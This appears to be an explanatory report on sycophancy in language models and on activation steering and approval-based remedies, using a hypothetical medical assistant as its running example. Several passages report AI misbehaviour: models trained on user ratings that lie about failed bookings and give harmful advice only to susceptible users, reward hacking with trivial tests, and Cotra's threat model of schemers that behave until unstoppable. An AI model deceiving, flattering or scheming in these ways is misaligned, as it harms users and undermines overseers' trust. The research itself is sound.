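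### The first vectors and the facts they cost

Early steering experiments used ordinary averaging. In 2023, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* built a vector from 5,000 contrast pairs and applied it to Llama 2 7B. Subtracting the vector made the model more truthful on TruthfulQA and adding it made the model less truthful, even though the pairs were about opinions, not facts.

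The follow-up, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, found similar effects in the chat version. Adding the vector made the model call 2 + 2 = 5 "an absolute truth". Subtracting it sometimes caused factual errors, because the model became more disagreeable in general. TruthfulQA scores could easily hide this fault, because a model that rejects whatever sounds agreeable will often avoid the misconceptions the benchmark tests for.

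Buchan's two-sided test also shows that this harm grows with steering strength. As the strength rose to 1, Llama 3 8B's agreement on topics where it had agreed with both sides fell from over 90% to 33%, while its agreement with true statements fell to 78%. Doubling the strength lowered these figures to 9% and 72%. Most of the harm to true statements had happened by strength 1, so weaker steering would reduce it but not avoid it. For example, the model became less willing to affirm that vaccines don't cause autism.

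Testing only false statements would have hidden the problem. The unsteered model agreed with false versions of well-established facts less than 6% of the time, so steering had almost no agreement to reduce and appeared harmless.

### Steering attention heads and single neurons

Changing only a few attention heads is more precise. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, a model answers a TruthfulQA question, the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. The published results give the accuracy of both answers and the share of right answers that the model drops. Together these determine how often it corrects a wrong answer:

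correction rate = (second accuracy − first accuracy × share kept) / (1 − first accuracy)

For unsteered Gemma 3 4B, this is (0.426 − 0.524 × 0.593) / 0.476, or about 24%. The table shows the formula's results for the other conditions.

| Intervention | Gemma: right answers dropped | Gemma: wrong answers corrected | Llama 3.2 3B: right answers dropped | Llama 3.2 3B: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
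| None | 40.7% | 24% | 51.7% | 25% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 29% | 37.5% | 28% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 31% | 42.7% | 17% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 34% | 44.2% | 21% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 39% | 25.0% | 22% |

Steering the heads made both models less likely to abandon correct answers when the user objected. Gemma also corrected more of its mistakes, while Llama corrected slightly fewer. The user never offered evidence, so this tests whether the models recheck their answers after an objection, not whether they accept a good reason.

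The Gemma result is also less certain than it looks. The percentages fit a test of 164 questions, a fifth of the dataset. If the test was that size, the unsteered model dropped 35 of its 86 right answers and the steered model dropped 31 of its 90. Llama improved much more, though steering in a random direction produced about a third of that improvement. On two other sets of questions, head steering lowered the share of right answers dropped by 0.9 to 7.6 percentage points.

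The steered replies again show that a model can apologise without giving in. After a challenge about dinosaurs, the steered Gemma apologised and told the user they were "absolutely correct" to question it, but then repeated the right answer. Steering for truthfulness, by contrast, made the answers before and after a challenge more accurate but didn't change the share of answers dropped when challenged.

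*Perturbation Probing* (2026) describes an even narrower intervention, aimed at false premises. Doubling the activations of ten neurons in Qwen3-4B raised the share of false premises the model corrected from 44% to 72% on 50 new prompts, and from 49% to 63% on 200 TruthfulQA questions. Every prompt in the first set contained a mistake, so a model that had begun to dispute premises whether or not they were true would also have scored higher. Testing the model on prompts with true premises would show whether that happened.

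### Scaling the activation instead of adding to it

A vector pushes every activation the same distance. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) instead stretches or shrinks what is already there. The method splits an activation's distance from the mean μ into a part a, which lies in a few directions associated with sycophancy and honesty, and a remainder b. It then computes

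h′ = μ + k²a + kb

where k runs from 0.5 to 1.8. At k = 1 nothing changes. At k = 1.5 the relevant part grows by a factor of 2.25 and the rest by 1.5, which should make the model more honest, while values below 1 should make it more sycophantic.

The two texts in each of the 200 training pairs end in the same answer token, and the order of the options determines whether that token stands for the user's choice. The directions therefore can't just encode a letter, as they could with the original CAA pairs, whose texts end in different letters. But a sycophantic answer differs from an honest one only when the user is wrong, so the pairs don't show how the model should respond to users who are right. Scaling also keeps each activation on the same side of the mean, so a high setting could exaggerate a mistaken tendency as easily as a sound one. Developers would have to test each value of k on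 users who are right as well as those who are wrong.

The same gap affects other internal remedies. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) warns that its remedy might also stop models from changing position for good reasons, and that its test set was too small to tell.

### Borrowing a sceptic

Steering against sycophancy may not require any examples of sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of steering vector on philosophical questions where the user had stated an opinion. The first kind were existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, which other researchers had computed from a model's replies while it played each role. The second was a CAA vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

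The vectors for the three critical roles changed the model's preference for the user's answer, measured in log-odds, by an average of 68% as much as the CAA vector on Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much on Qwen 3 32B. On Gemma, the Skeptic vector lowered the rate of siding with the user by 9.6 points, slightly more than the CAA vector's 8.9. The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector, so developers don't have to find one particular direction to reduce sycophancy, and steering toward a general stance of doubt can also reduce it.

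On Qwen, random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy, and the critical roles did better than the random average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model. Random vectors did almost nothing on Gemma, so the Gemma result is better evidence for the roles. A role's name doesn't reliably predict its effect. Peacekeeper and other agreeable roles didn't reliably increase sycophancy, and a Contrarian vector reduced it on Gemma when added but on Qwen when subtracted. Developers still need sycophancy data to choose the sign and strength.

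Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false claims to test whether the steered model still accepted the truth. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, it stated the correct fact in all 16 cases. Three of its replies with the Devil's Advocate vector were too unclear to grade. In an abstract on the conference's website, the researchers say role vectors, "unlike CAA", stay accurate when the user is right, but in the full paper the CAA vector also scores 16 out of 16.

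A perfect score on eight true claims is weak evidence that a model reliably accepts true claims. A model that wrongly rejected 14% of them would still pass all eight about 30% of the time. Replies also passed if they contained the correct fact anywhere, so a model could pass by telling a correct user that it "must respectfully disagree" and then repeating what the user had said. Before using a sceptical vector for drug warnings, the medical assistant's developers would need to test the assistant on hundreds of correct statements from users and count how often it plainly agrees.

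## Can sycophancy be turned to advantage?

A model's readiness to please might be useful, because a model that adapts to what people want may also adapt to people who want the truth. Steering with a sceptical vector tries to suppress this readiness, whereas inoculation prompting already makes limited use of it by requesting sycophancy in training so that it appears less often afterwards. Three other proposals go further. Developers could tell the model that honesty pleases the user, rely on its readiness to yield so that users can correct its mistakes, or build the system to choose the actions a well-informed judge would approve of.

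### Telling the model that honesty pleases

A model trained to write what people approve of has to infer from the prompt what a particular person will approve of. If a user tells the medical assistant that its warning about warfarin sounds wrong, agreeing may look like the best way to please them. If the user adds that they would rather be corrected than agreed with, a correction becomes the pleasing answer, even if the model is no more honest in general.

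In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tried the idea on a reward model rather than an assistant. They started every conversation scored by the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. They then used the reward model, with and without this exchange, to select the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. The answers selected with the exchange were consistently less sycophantic.

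A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The earlier Claude model wrote 4,096 replies to each, prompted to agree with the user's mistake. For the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge, which always chose a truthful reply if there was one, would still have chosen a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time. Over the whole set, asking the reward model for truthful replies helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than the perfect judge.

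Part of the reason is probably that Sharma and colleagues defined the hardest misconceptions as the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. Asking for the truth can help when a model has the right answer and would otherwise not give it, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

The same experiments suggest a more practical way to make honest replies pleasing. The ordinary reward model scored a convincing sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, although the sycophantic reply still won for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The medical assistant should therefore explain its warnings, and its developers should make sure the honest replies in their preference data are as well written as the flattering ones.

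Instructions to the assistant itself have had mixed results. In the attention-head experiments, an instruction to stay truthful helped Llama keep its correct answers but did not help Gemma. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared an instruction not to be sycophantic with two ways of turning the user's statements into questions, and both reduced sycophancy substantially more than the instruction did. For the medical assistant, this would mean changing "ibuprofen is fine with warfarin" to "is ibuprofen fine with warfarin?" The question no longer states a belief for the model to agree with, whereas an instruction leaves the belief in the prompt and tells the model not to defer to it.

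An instruction not to be sycophantic also doesn't specify what would please the user, so AISI's comparison is only indirect evidence about this proposal. A direct test would compare that instruction with a statement that the user will be glad to be corrected, and measure the cave rate and the correction rate.

A model could also respond by producing disagreement that the user enjoys. Goedecke argues in *Advanced AI sycophancy* that newer models flatter educated users with mild, easily answered objections, which let the users feel that they appreciate rigorous criticism. His evidence is anecdotal. When he followed a model's suggestion to reorder an argument, the same model sometimes suggested changing it back in a new conversation. The two orders may have been equally good, and a model asked for suggestions will usually find one. But if Goedecke is right, a user who asked the medical assistant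 for blunt criticism might get a quibble about when to take a tablet and no warning about bleeding. Counting how often a model disagrees would not reveal this problem.

### Letting users correct the model

A model that easily changes its answers when challenged will also correct its mistakes easily. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) disputed the answers that three leading 2024 models gave to maths and medical questions. In 43.52% of all cases the model changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in 14.66% it changed a right answer to a wrong one. Fanous and colleagues call both sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses the same test but counts only the changes to wrong answers, because correcting a mistake is not clearly an error.

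About three quarters of the changes were therefore improvements. This doesn't show that the models yielded more readily when they were wrong, because both figures are shares of all cases and depend on how many answers were wrong at the start. If 50 of every 100 answers started out wrong, the models would have corrected 87% of their wrong answers and abandoned 29% of their right ones. If 80 started out wrong, they would have corrected 54% and abandoned 73%.

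Improvements far outnumbered losses in maths, but the two were nearly even in medicine. The overall figures therefore give little support for a medical assistant that yields easily. Rebuttals that cited a source caused the most changes from correct to wrong answers, so a model that yields to whatever looks like evidence is easy to mislead.

Whether yielding to the user helps depends on who is right. In 100 disagreements, for example, the user might be right in 30, the model in 60 and neither in 10.

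| How the model responds | Right answers where the user is right | Right answers where the model is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Yields half the time, whoever is right | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Never yields | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Yields in 80% of cases where the user is right and 20% where the model is right | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Yields only when the user is right | 30 | 60 | 90 |

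If a is how often the model yields when the user is right, and b is how often it yields when the model is right, then

right answers = 30a + 60(1 − b)

If a and b are equal, the total is 60 − 30a, so more yielding makes the answers worse. Yielding does better than never yielding only if 30a is larger than 60b, meaning a is more than twice b, so any gain depends entirely on telling the two groups of cases apart.

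The required difference grows as models improve. Suppose a stronger model is right in 90 of the disagreements and the user in 5. If it still yields 80% of the time when the user is right and 20% of the time when the model is right, it gives 4 + 72 = 76 right answers, while never yielding gives 90. Yielding would help only if the stronger model were more than 18 times as likely to yield when the user is right as when the model is right.

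Some mistakes also do more harm than others. In the original case, yielding to 80% of good corrections and 20% of bad ones gains 24 right answers and loses 12. If wrongly withdrawing a warning about bleeding does more than twice the harm that accepting a good correction prevents, the medical assistant would do better never to yield than to yield at those rates. When neither side is right, yielding only replaces one wrong answer with another, so the assistant needs to consult a reliable reference.

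Training can improve a model's ability to tell the cases apart. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports a training method that made models' answers to scientific questions more robust without making the models less adaptable. Other attempts have made models stubborn. Ma and colleagues' training, for example, lowered both the cave rate and the correction rate.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* excludes changes of position in response to better evidence from its definition of sycophancy, so a model that yielded only to good reasons would no longer be sycophantic. Developers who want users to correct a model should therefore train it to respond to reasons. A sycophantic model would accept some of the same corrections, but only because users are sometimes right.

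### Building on approval

The most ambitious proposal bases all of a system's decisions on approval. In the 2010s, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents, which estimate how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then take the action with the highest expected rating. An agent that pursued a fixed goal might reach it in ways that nobody would approve of.

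This can differ from sycophancy in what the overseer judges. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* explains the difference using an argument by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximise future approval has a reason to deceive the overseer, because a deceived overseer may approve. If the agent instead evaluates its plans by the overseer's present standards, a plan to deceive the overseer scores badly straight away. For example, if the medical assistant planned to leave out the warning about bleeding to get a better rating, the user might like the shorter reply but would object to the plan.

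The essay compares this with someone who is proud of being honest and admires a mentor who values honesty. Such a person usually wouldn't fake honesty to the mentor, even if sure to get away with it, because they can imagine the mentor's disapproval. The comparison suggests that an intelligent system can have this kind of motivation, but it doesn't show how to build such a system.

The essay also describes two unsolved problems. A system might consider billions of plans, far more than any person could inspect, so it would need a learned substitute for the overseer. The substitute's judgements could drift from the real person's. The substitute would also be limited by what the overseer understands, a serious handicap if the system is supposed to invent something new.

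Ratings must also reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that two drugs are safe together and can either say so or tell the user to check with a pharmacist. If the judge gives 1 to the better reply and 0 to the other, saying the drugs are safe has an expected rating of 0.99, so the assistant says it. If the judge instead gives −1,000 to a reply that leads to serious bleeding, the expected rating falls to 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and sending the user to the pharmacist is better.

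Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related idea in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model can learn to take an early action because it makes later rewards easier to get. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

ordinary training: reward now + rewards from later steps

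MONA: reward now + overseer's approval of this step

In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA did not encourage easy tests, because the test-writing step earned no reward when the program later passed them.

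Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't solve sycophancy. A flattering reply can win approval in a single step, so even without later rewards the model has an incentive to mislead the person who rates that step. They also found that manipulation over several steps can return when approval depends on outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that if approval depended entirely on outcomes, the method would become ordinary reinforcement learning again. A pharmacist who rates the medical assistant's replies should therefore do so before learning whether the user was pleased.

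### Sycophants and schemers

Another argument is that a model devoted to approval would be safer than some alternatives. In a 2021 essay, the researcher Ajeya Cotra distinguished three kinds of advanced model that could all do well in training. A "saint" would genuinely try to help people, a "sycophant" would single-mindedly pursue their approval, and a "schemer" would have some other goal and behave well only until people could no longer stop it.

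Developers would have some influence over a sycophant, because they could change its behaviour by changing what they approved of. Cotra writes that optimists suggest developers could reward sycophants for reporting misconduct by other models. Pessimists reply that most models might be schemers, which wouldn't care about such rewards and might cooperate with each other once they were collectively powerful enough.

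Even a sycophantic model could be dangerous. In one of Cotra's examples, a financial adviser model that earns approval for high returns puts its customers' money into Ponzi schemes, because the returns look excellent for a while. If people discovered this and penalized the model, it might become honest, or it might learn to hide what it was doing.

Sycophancy in today's chatbots is weak evidence that a model is a sycophant in Cotra's sense. A model can pick up the habit of agreeing too readily from its training data without pursuing approval in general. A schemer would also have reason to please its evaluators during training, so developers can't infer from pleasant behaviour that a model will continue to act for approval.

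### When the judge is easy to win over

All these forms of approval depend on the quality of the judge. Users are the cheapest judges. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model initially behaved well, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use and lie about failed bookings.

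In one case that closely resembles the medical assistant's work, a transplant patient was tempted to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained model advised the patient to trust their gut and said that one missed dose wouldn't make a huge difference. In the simulation, users who took harmful advice like this had a good experience at first and could rate the rest of the conversation more highly before any harm occurred.

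Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations susceptible, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from stored notes about their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Average satisfaction would not reveal this. Two standard sycophancy tests did not reveal it either, since the model scored about the same on them as before training. The notes made susceptible users fairly easy to recognise, but in further experiments where half the users were susceptible, the model could also learn to recognise them from subtler cues in what they wrote.

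Attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Mixing in safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking.

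The users in these experiments were simulated, but real people also reward flattery. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science* with 2,405 participants, who read about conflicts or discussed their own with an AI model. After sycophantic replies, participants were 10–28% less willing to apologise or help resolve the conflict. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received non-sycophantic ones.

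The participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the sycophantic model again. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), they also judged the two kinds of model equally objective. The participants were all English speakers living in the United States, so the effects may differ elsewhere. But for this kind of advice, training on satisfaction would reward the replies that did the most harm, even if no users were unusually susceptible.

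Paid raters have an advantage over users, because a model normally knows nothing about the person who will rate it and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. Raters can still be wrong, though. When Sharma and colleagues asked crowd-workers to choose between true and false replies without looking anything up, the workers were less reliable on harder misconceptions. For the medical assistant, pharmacists with access to references would be much better judges than users or ordinary raters.

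### What the user should decide

The *Science* study gives a further reason to let users choose how friendly an assistant is, as long as the facts stay the same. The harm in that study came from what the replies endorsed. Whether they sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like had no significant effect on how participants judged their own fault or on their willingness to resolve the conflict.

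Users also know things that the assistant doesn't, such as their symptoms, the medicines they take and which side effects they are willing to tolerate. The assistant should normally accept what they say about these without asking for a reason, but it shouldn't automatically accept the conclusions they draw. If a user says they have taken ibuprofen with warfarin for a year without bleeding, the assistant should believe them but still warn them about the combination, because a year without bleeding doesn't show that it is safe.

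Preferences are harder to separate from judgement in personal advice. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis by Anthropic that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Few questions on these subjects have an answer that anyone can look up, and the user's own values are often relevant.

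Even so, a user who asks about a quarrel with a friend can decide whether the friendship is worth saving, but may not be the best judge of whether the friend had a reason to be hurt. The sycophantic replies in the *Science* study barely mentioned the other person's point of view. A better assistant would accept what the user wants from the friendship and explain how the friend might see the quarrel. Similarly, if a patient refuses a treatment, the medical assistant should respect that decision and help the patient manage the consequences, but it shouldn't lower its estimate of the risk to make the patient feel better.

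## Testing a steered model

An assistant that respects users' decisions and holds to the facts has to yield in some conversations and stand firm in others. Testers need to check both kinds of conversation, because a steering vector can work well in the ones its developers had in mind and do harm in others.

### A test plan for the medical assistant

A plan for a vector that makes the medical assistant firmer needs six parts.

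1. Target contexts. The user objects to a right answer without giving a reason, and testers count how often the assistant drops the answer.
2. Cases where the opposite behaviour is right. The user gives a good reason to change a wrong answer, and testers count how often the assistant changes it.
3. Near misses. The message looks like an objection but calls for no resistance, such as a true statement about a medicine in an irritated tone.
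4. Ordinary tasks, such as dose calculations and questions about long leaflets.
5. Several strengths, including zero and at least one above the strength the developers expect to use.
6. A plain prompt as a rival. A written instruction asks for the same behaviour, and the unsteered assistant follows it in the same conversations.

The figures below are invented. Each row covers 200 conversations, which the testers run under all four conditions.

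| Conversations | What testers count | Unsteered | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare objection to a right answer | Right answers dropped | 60 | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Good reason to change a wrong answer | Corrections accepted | 180 | 165 | 120 | 174 |
| True statement in an irritated tone | Plain agreement | 192 | 186 | 150 | 190 |
| Dose calculation | Right doses | 184 | 182 | 171 | 183 |

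At strength 1, the assistant wrongly drops 12 answers in 200, or 6%. For a share p measured on n conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 3 percentage points here. The unsteered assistant dropped 30%, plus or minus 6 points, so chance can't explain the improvement. But accepted corrections fall from 180 to 120. The vector saves 48 right answers in the first row and loses 60 good corrections in the second, so it has taught the assistant to be contrary. The third row points the same way, because the assistant now disputes or hedges true statements that it used to accept. A developer who ran only the first row would have released it.

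The written instruction does at least as well in every row as the vector at strength 0.5, which otherwise looks like a fair compromise. Some of these gaps are too small to be sure of with 200 conversations, but they give no reason to prefer the vector. Such a reason would have to come from a further test in which users try to talk the assistant out of its instructions.

Testers should choose the steering strength on one half of the conversations and report results on the other half, as *AxBench* (2025) does with its test instructions. They should also compare the conditions one conversation at a time. Of the 12 answers the assistant dropped at strength 1, perhaps 8 were also dropped without steering and 4 were kept. The vector may have worked backwards in those 4 conversations, which the totals wouldn't show. If the developers used inoculation prompting, testers should also include prompts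 that might bring back a hidden habit.

### Vectors that work backwards

Steering often has the reverse of its intended effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built averaged vectors from 40 datasets of two-choice questions. For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended.

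Suppose the difference for one question is −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, which gives a slope of 1.5. For a second question it is 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives a slope of −0.5. The average slope is 0.5, so the vector appears to work weakly, although it pushes the model the wrong way on the second question. In several of the datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

The labels on the answers were part of the cause. Tan and colleagues had balanced their training data between A and B and between Yes and No, so the vector couldn't simply encode a label. Steering still worked better when the wanted answer had one label rather than the other, and the favoured label varied between datasets. Testers can catch this by swapping the labels and measuring the slopes again.

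Most vectors that worked on the original prompts kept working when the researchers added instructions for or against the behaviour, though less well on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) later found the same fault. Every kind of training prompt produced a vector that helped on average but moved between 29% and 43% of test questions the wrong way. The related thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes two warning signs that engineers can check before steering. One is poor agreement between the contrast pairs, measured by the cosine between each pair's difference and the finished vector. The toy differences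 (1.4, 0.6, −1) and (0.6, −0.6, −1), which averaged to (1, 0, −1), have cosines of 0.93 and 0.86 with that average, so they agree well. The other is overlap between the two sides of the pairs when the engineer projects their activations onto the vector. Across 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B, steering tended to be more reliable when the pairs agreed more and their two sides overlapped less.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. Raising the strength to 8 moved the answer scores almost every time, but it is a poor fix because the text often became incoherent or went off topic. In the same tests, a vector's name was a weak guide to its use. For six of the seven datasets, the vector that most often moved answers in the right direction came from a different dataset, and in one of those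 six cases it pointed partly opposite to the dataset's own vector.

The usable range of strengths also varies with the model, the concept and the way the vector was made, so a strength copied from someone else's experiment is of little use. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered models towards explaining things by analogy. Gemma 2 did best at a strength of 1 and collapsed at 1.5 and above, while Qwen 2.5 was still improving at 2. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on three small models and found that the range depends heavily on the concept and somewhat less on the prompt. On two of the models, vectors taken from probes needed about 20 times the strength of vectors made by averaging.

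An accurate probe also doesn't guarantee a useful steering vector. In *AxBench*, linear probes detected concepts about as well as any method, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1, but steering with the same probes scored only 0.098 out of 2. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether steering could make models admit in their reasoning that a hint had influenced them. Only Gemma 3 12B responded measurably, and steering had the smallest effect for the hint whose admission was easiest to detect from the model's activations.

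A vector can even have the opposite of its intended effect across the whole range of strengths. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) built one for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Adding it should have made the writing more formal, but in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising the strength from −1 to 1 doubled the contractions per reply and removed some headings. That test had only 16 examples, but the 14-billion-parameter version showed the same reversal.

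### One vector, four tasks

All of this assumes that a vector represents one concept, even if it expresses it unreliably. The assumption comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, described two consequences of the hypothesis in 2024. A longer vector should mean more of the same concept, and the sum of two vectors should mean both concepts together.

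Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples to both in ordinary language models. In the first, Hewitt trained a single vector to steer a model towards four different tasks, such as writing in a negative tone, at four different strengths. At each strength, the model does only the matching task. In the second, two vectors each steer well for their own task, but adding both makes the model do a third, unrelated task.

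A small calculation makes this less mysterious. Let x be how far an activation extends along the vector, and suppose a later layer computes

max(0, x − 2) − 2 max(0, x − 3) + max(0, x − 4)

Adding a vector is a linear operation, but the layers that then process it are not linear. For example, feed-forward layers can compute a function of the steering strength x that is 0 when x is 1, 1 when x is 3, and 0 again when x is 5, so anything it triggers appears only at medium strengths. Similarly, a unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1.5) stays at 0 when one of x and y is 1 and the other is 0, but switches on when both are 1.

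Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd properties, so they may not correspond to anything the model uses. Hewitt answers this objection by arguing that averaged vectors are no more clearly natural, since the mean of many activations is also strange, and that vectors found by training steer better. An objection based on naturalness would need to define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

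That reply puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it leaves open how often an ordinary averaged vector behaves like this, because an optimiser with thousands of numbers to adjust can find rare cases. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may act linearly. Still, the experiments show that linearity isn't guaranteed. The label "firmness" describes what a vector did at the strengths tested, and the vector may do something else at twice the strength.

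Testers of the medical assistant need to try every strength that a gate or a user's slider could select, and a judge needs to read the replies for anything unexpected. A firmness score alone would not show if the replies started to change the subject at strength 1.4. If the assistant also has a warmth vector, the testers must run both vectors together, as the earlier results on combining behaviours suggested.

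### Damage close to the target

General benchmarks can miss the most important damage. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) studied steering as a repair for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. They found 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given harmful help, and paired each harmful prompt with 29 related prompts. Nineteen of these make the same request in different words, spelling or languages. Five keep the structure of the request but ask for something harmless, and five use its alarming words in a harmless question.

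A good repair makes the model refuse the first group and answer the other two. CAST, the threshold gate that failed on mathematics in other tests, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MMLU exam by only 0.07 percentage points here, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. On Gemma 3 4B, CAST lowered the exam score by 0.52 points and the share of harmless neighbours answered by 22 points. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt was worse, and Gemma then answered 28.4% of the harmless neighbours.

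The two harmless groups also help diagnose why a steered model refuses harmless requests. With AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' matrix method, Llama rarely refused a harmless request because of an alarming word, but it often refused harmless requests structured like harmful ones. An engineer who sees that pattern should add harmless prompts with different structures to the training data.

The same design suits the medical assistant. Starting from "that sounds wrong to me", testers could write three groups of messages. The first would be differently worded objections that give no reason, the second similarly phrased messages that give one, and the third harmless messages that include the word "wrong", such as one from a user who picked up the wrong box at the pharmacy. The assistant should be firm only in its replies to the first group.

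Grading also needs care. Canesse and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label refusals, and it agreed with the majority of three people on 92.6% of 202 cases. That is accurate enough to detect a fall of 26 points. But a grader that is wrong in 7% of cases could account for most of the assistant's 6% rate of dropped answers, so people should read the replies that determine that rate.

### How steering distracts a model

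Some of the damage comes from attention. An attention head decides how much to read from an earlier token by comparing a query q, computed at the current token, with the earlier token's key k. The score is q · k/√d, where d is the length of the two lists, and the head converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, examined steering that adds a vector r to the query at strength λ:

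new score = old score + λ(r · k)/√d

In practice, r · k differs between tokens, so steering moves attention from some tokens to others. If r · k were the same for every token, each token's share of attention wouldn't change. Suppose a head gives the word "warfarin" a score of 2 and nine other tokens a score of 0. Warfarin gets 45% of the attention. If steering lowers its score by 1 relative to the rest, its share falls to 23%.

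This matters because attention heads concentrate on a few tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. Luo and colleagues found that steering often drew attention away from these tokens, and more so at higher strengths. The effect is easy to recognise in a model's output. A model steered towards power-seeking said a maths problem hadn't given the price of a pizza, when the price was in the prompt. A medical assistant with the same fault would tell users they hadn't mentioned which medicines they take when they had.

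Preventing every shift in attention also removed most of the steering effect, so the researchers propose a selective remedy. For each head, they collect the differences between the keys of tokens that get a lot of attention and the keys of tokens that get little. They find the few directions that account for 90% of these differences and delete those directions from r. They do this only in the 20% of heads where r disturbs attention most.

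On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary query steering raised the TruthfulQA score from 46.1 to 66.1, and the corrected version raised it to 65.9. Averaged over all the steering tasks, accuracy on school maths fell from 75.2% to 22.5% with ordinary query steering and to 66.6% with the correction. Luo and colleagues report that the correction reduced the overall damage by a factor of five to seven and kept more than 95% of the steering effect. In texts of 16,000 tokens, the model found a hidden fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with the correction.

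The long-text test covered one model and one trivial behaviour, putting replies in quotation marks. The remedy also applies only to vectors added to queries. A vector in the residual stream changes queries, keys and everything else, so the remedy doesn't carry over directly. Bao and colleagues' method of steering only four prompt tokens is an alternative for such vectors, and they found that it too disturbs attention less than steering every token.

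### Is a prompt better?

In the original *AxBench* comparison, written instructions scored highest, averaging 0.894 out of 2 across two Gemma 2 models. The best fine-tuning method scored 0.741, averaged vectors scored 0.239, and features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.165.

Better steering methods have since closed much of this gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled autoencoder features using posts that people had tagged by topic, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering with these features came close to the performance of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but not to that of prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes the activations of some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce. Their method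 learns a strength for each token by imitating the prompt, and it compares well with prompting on *AxBench*.

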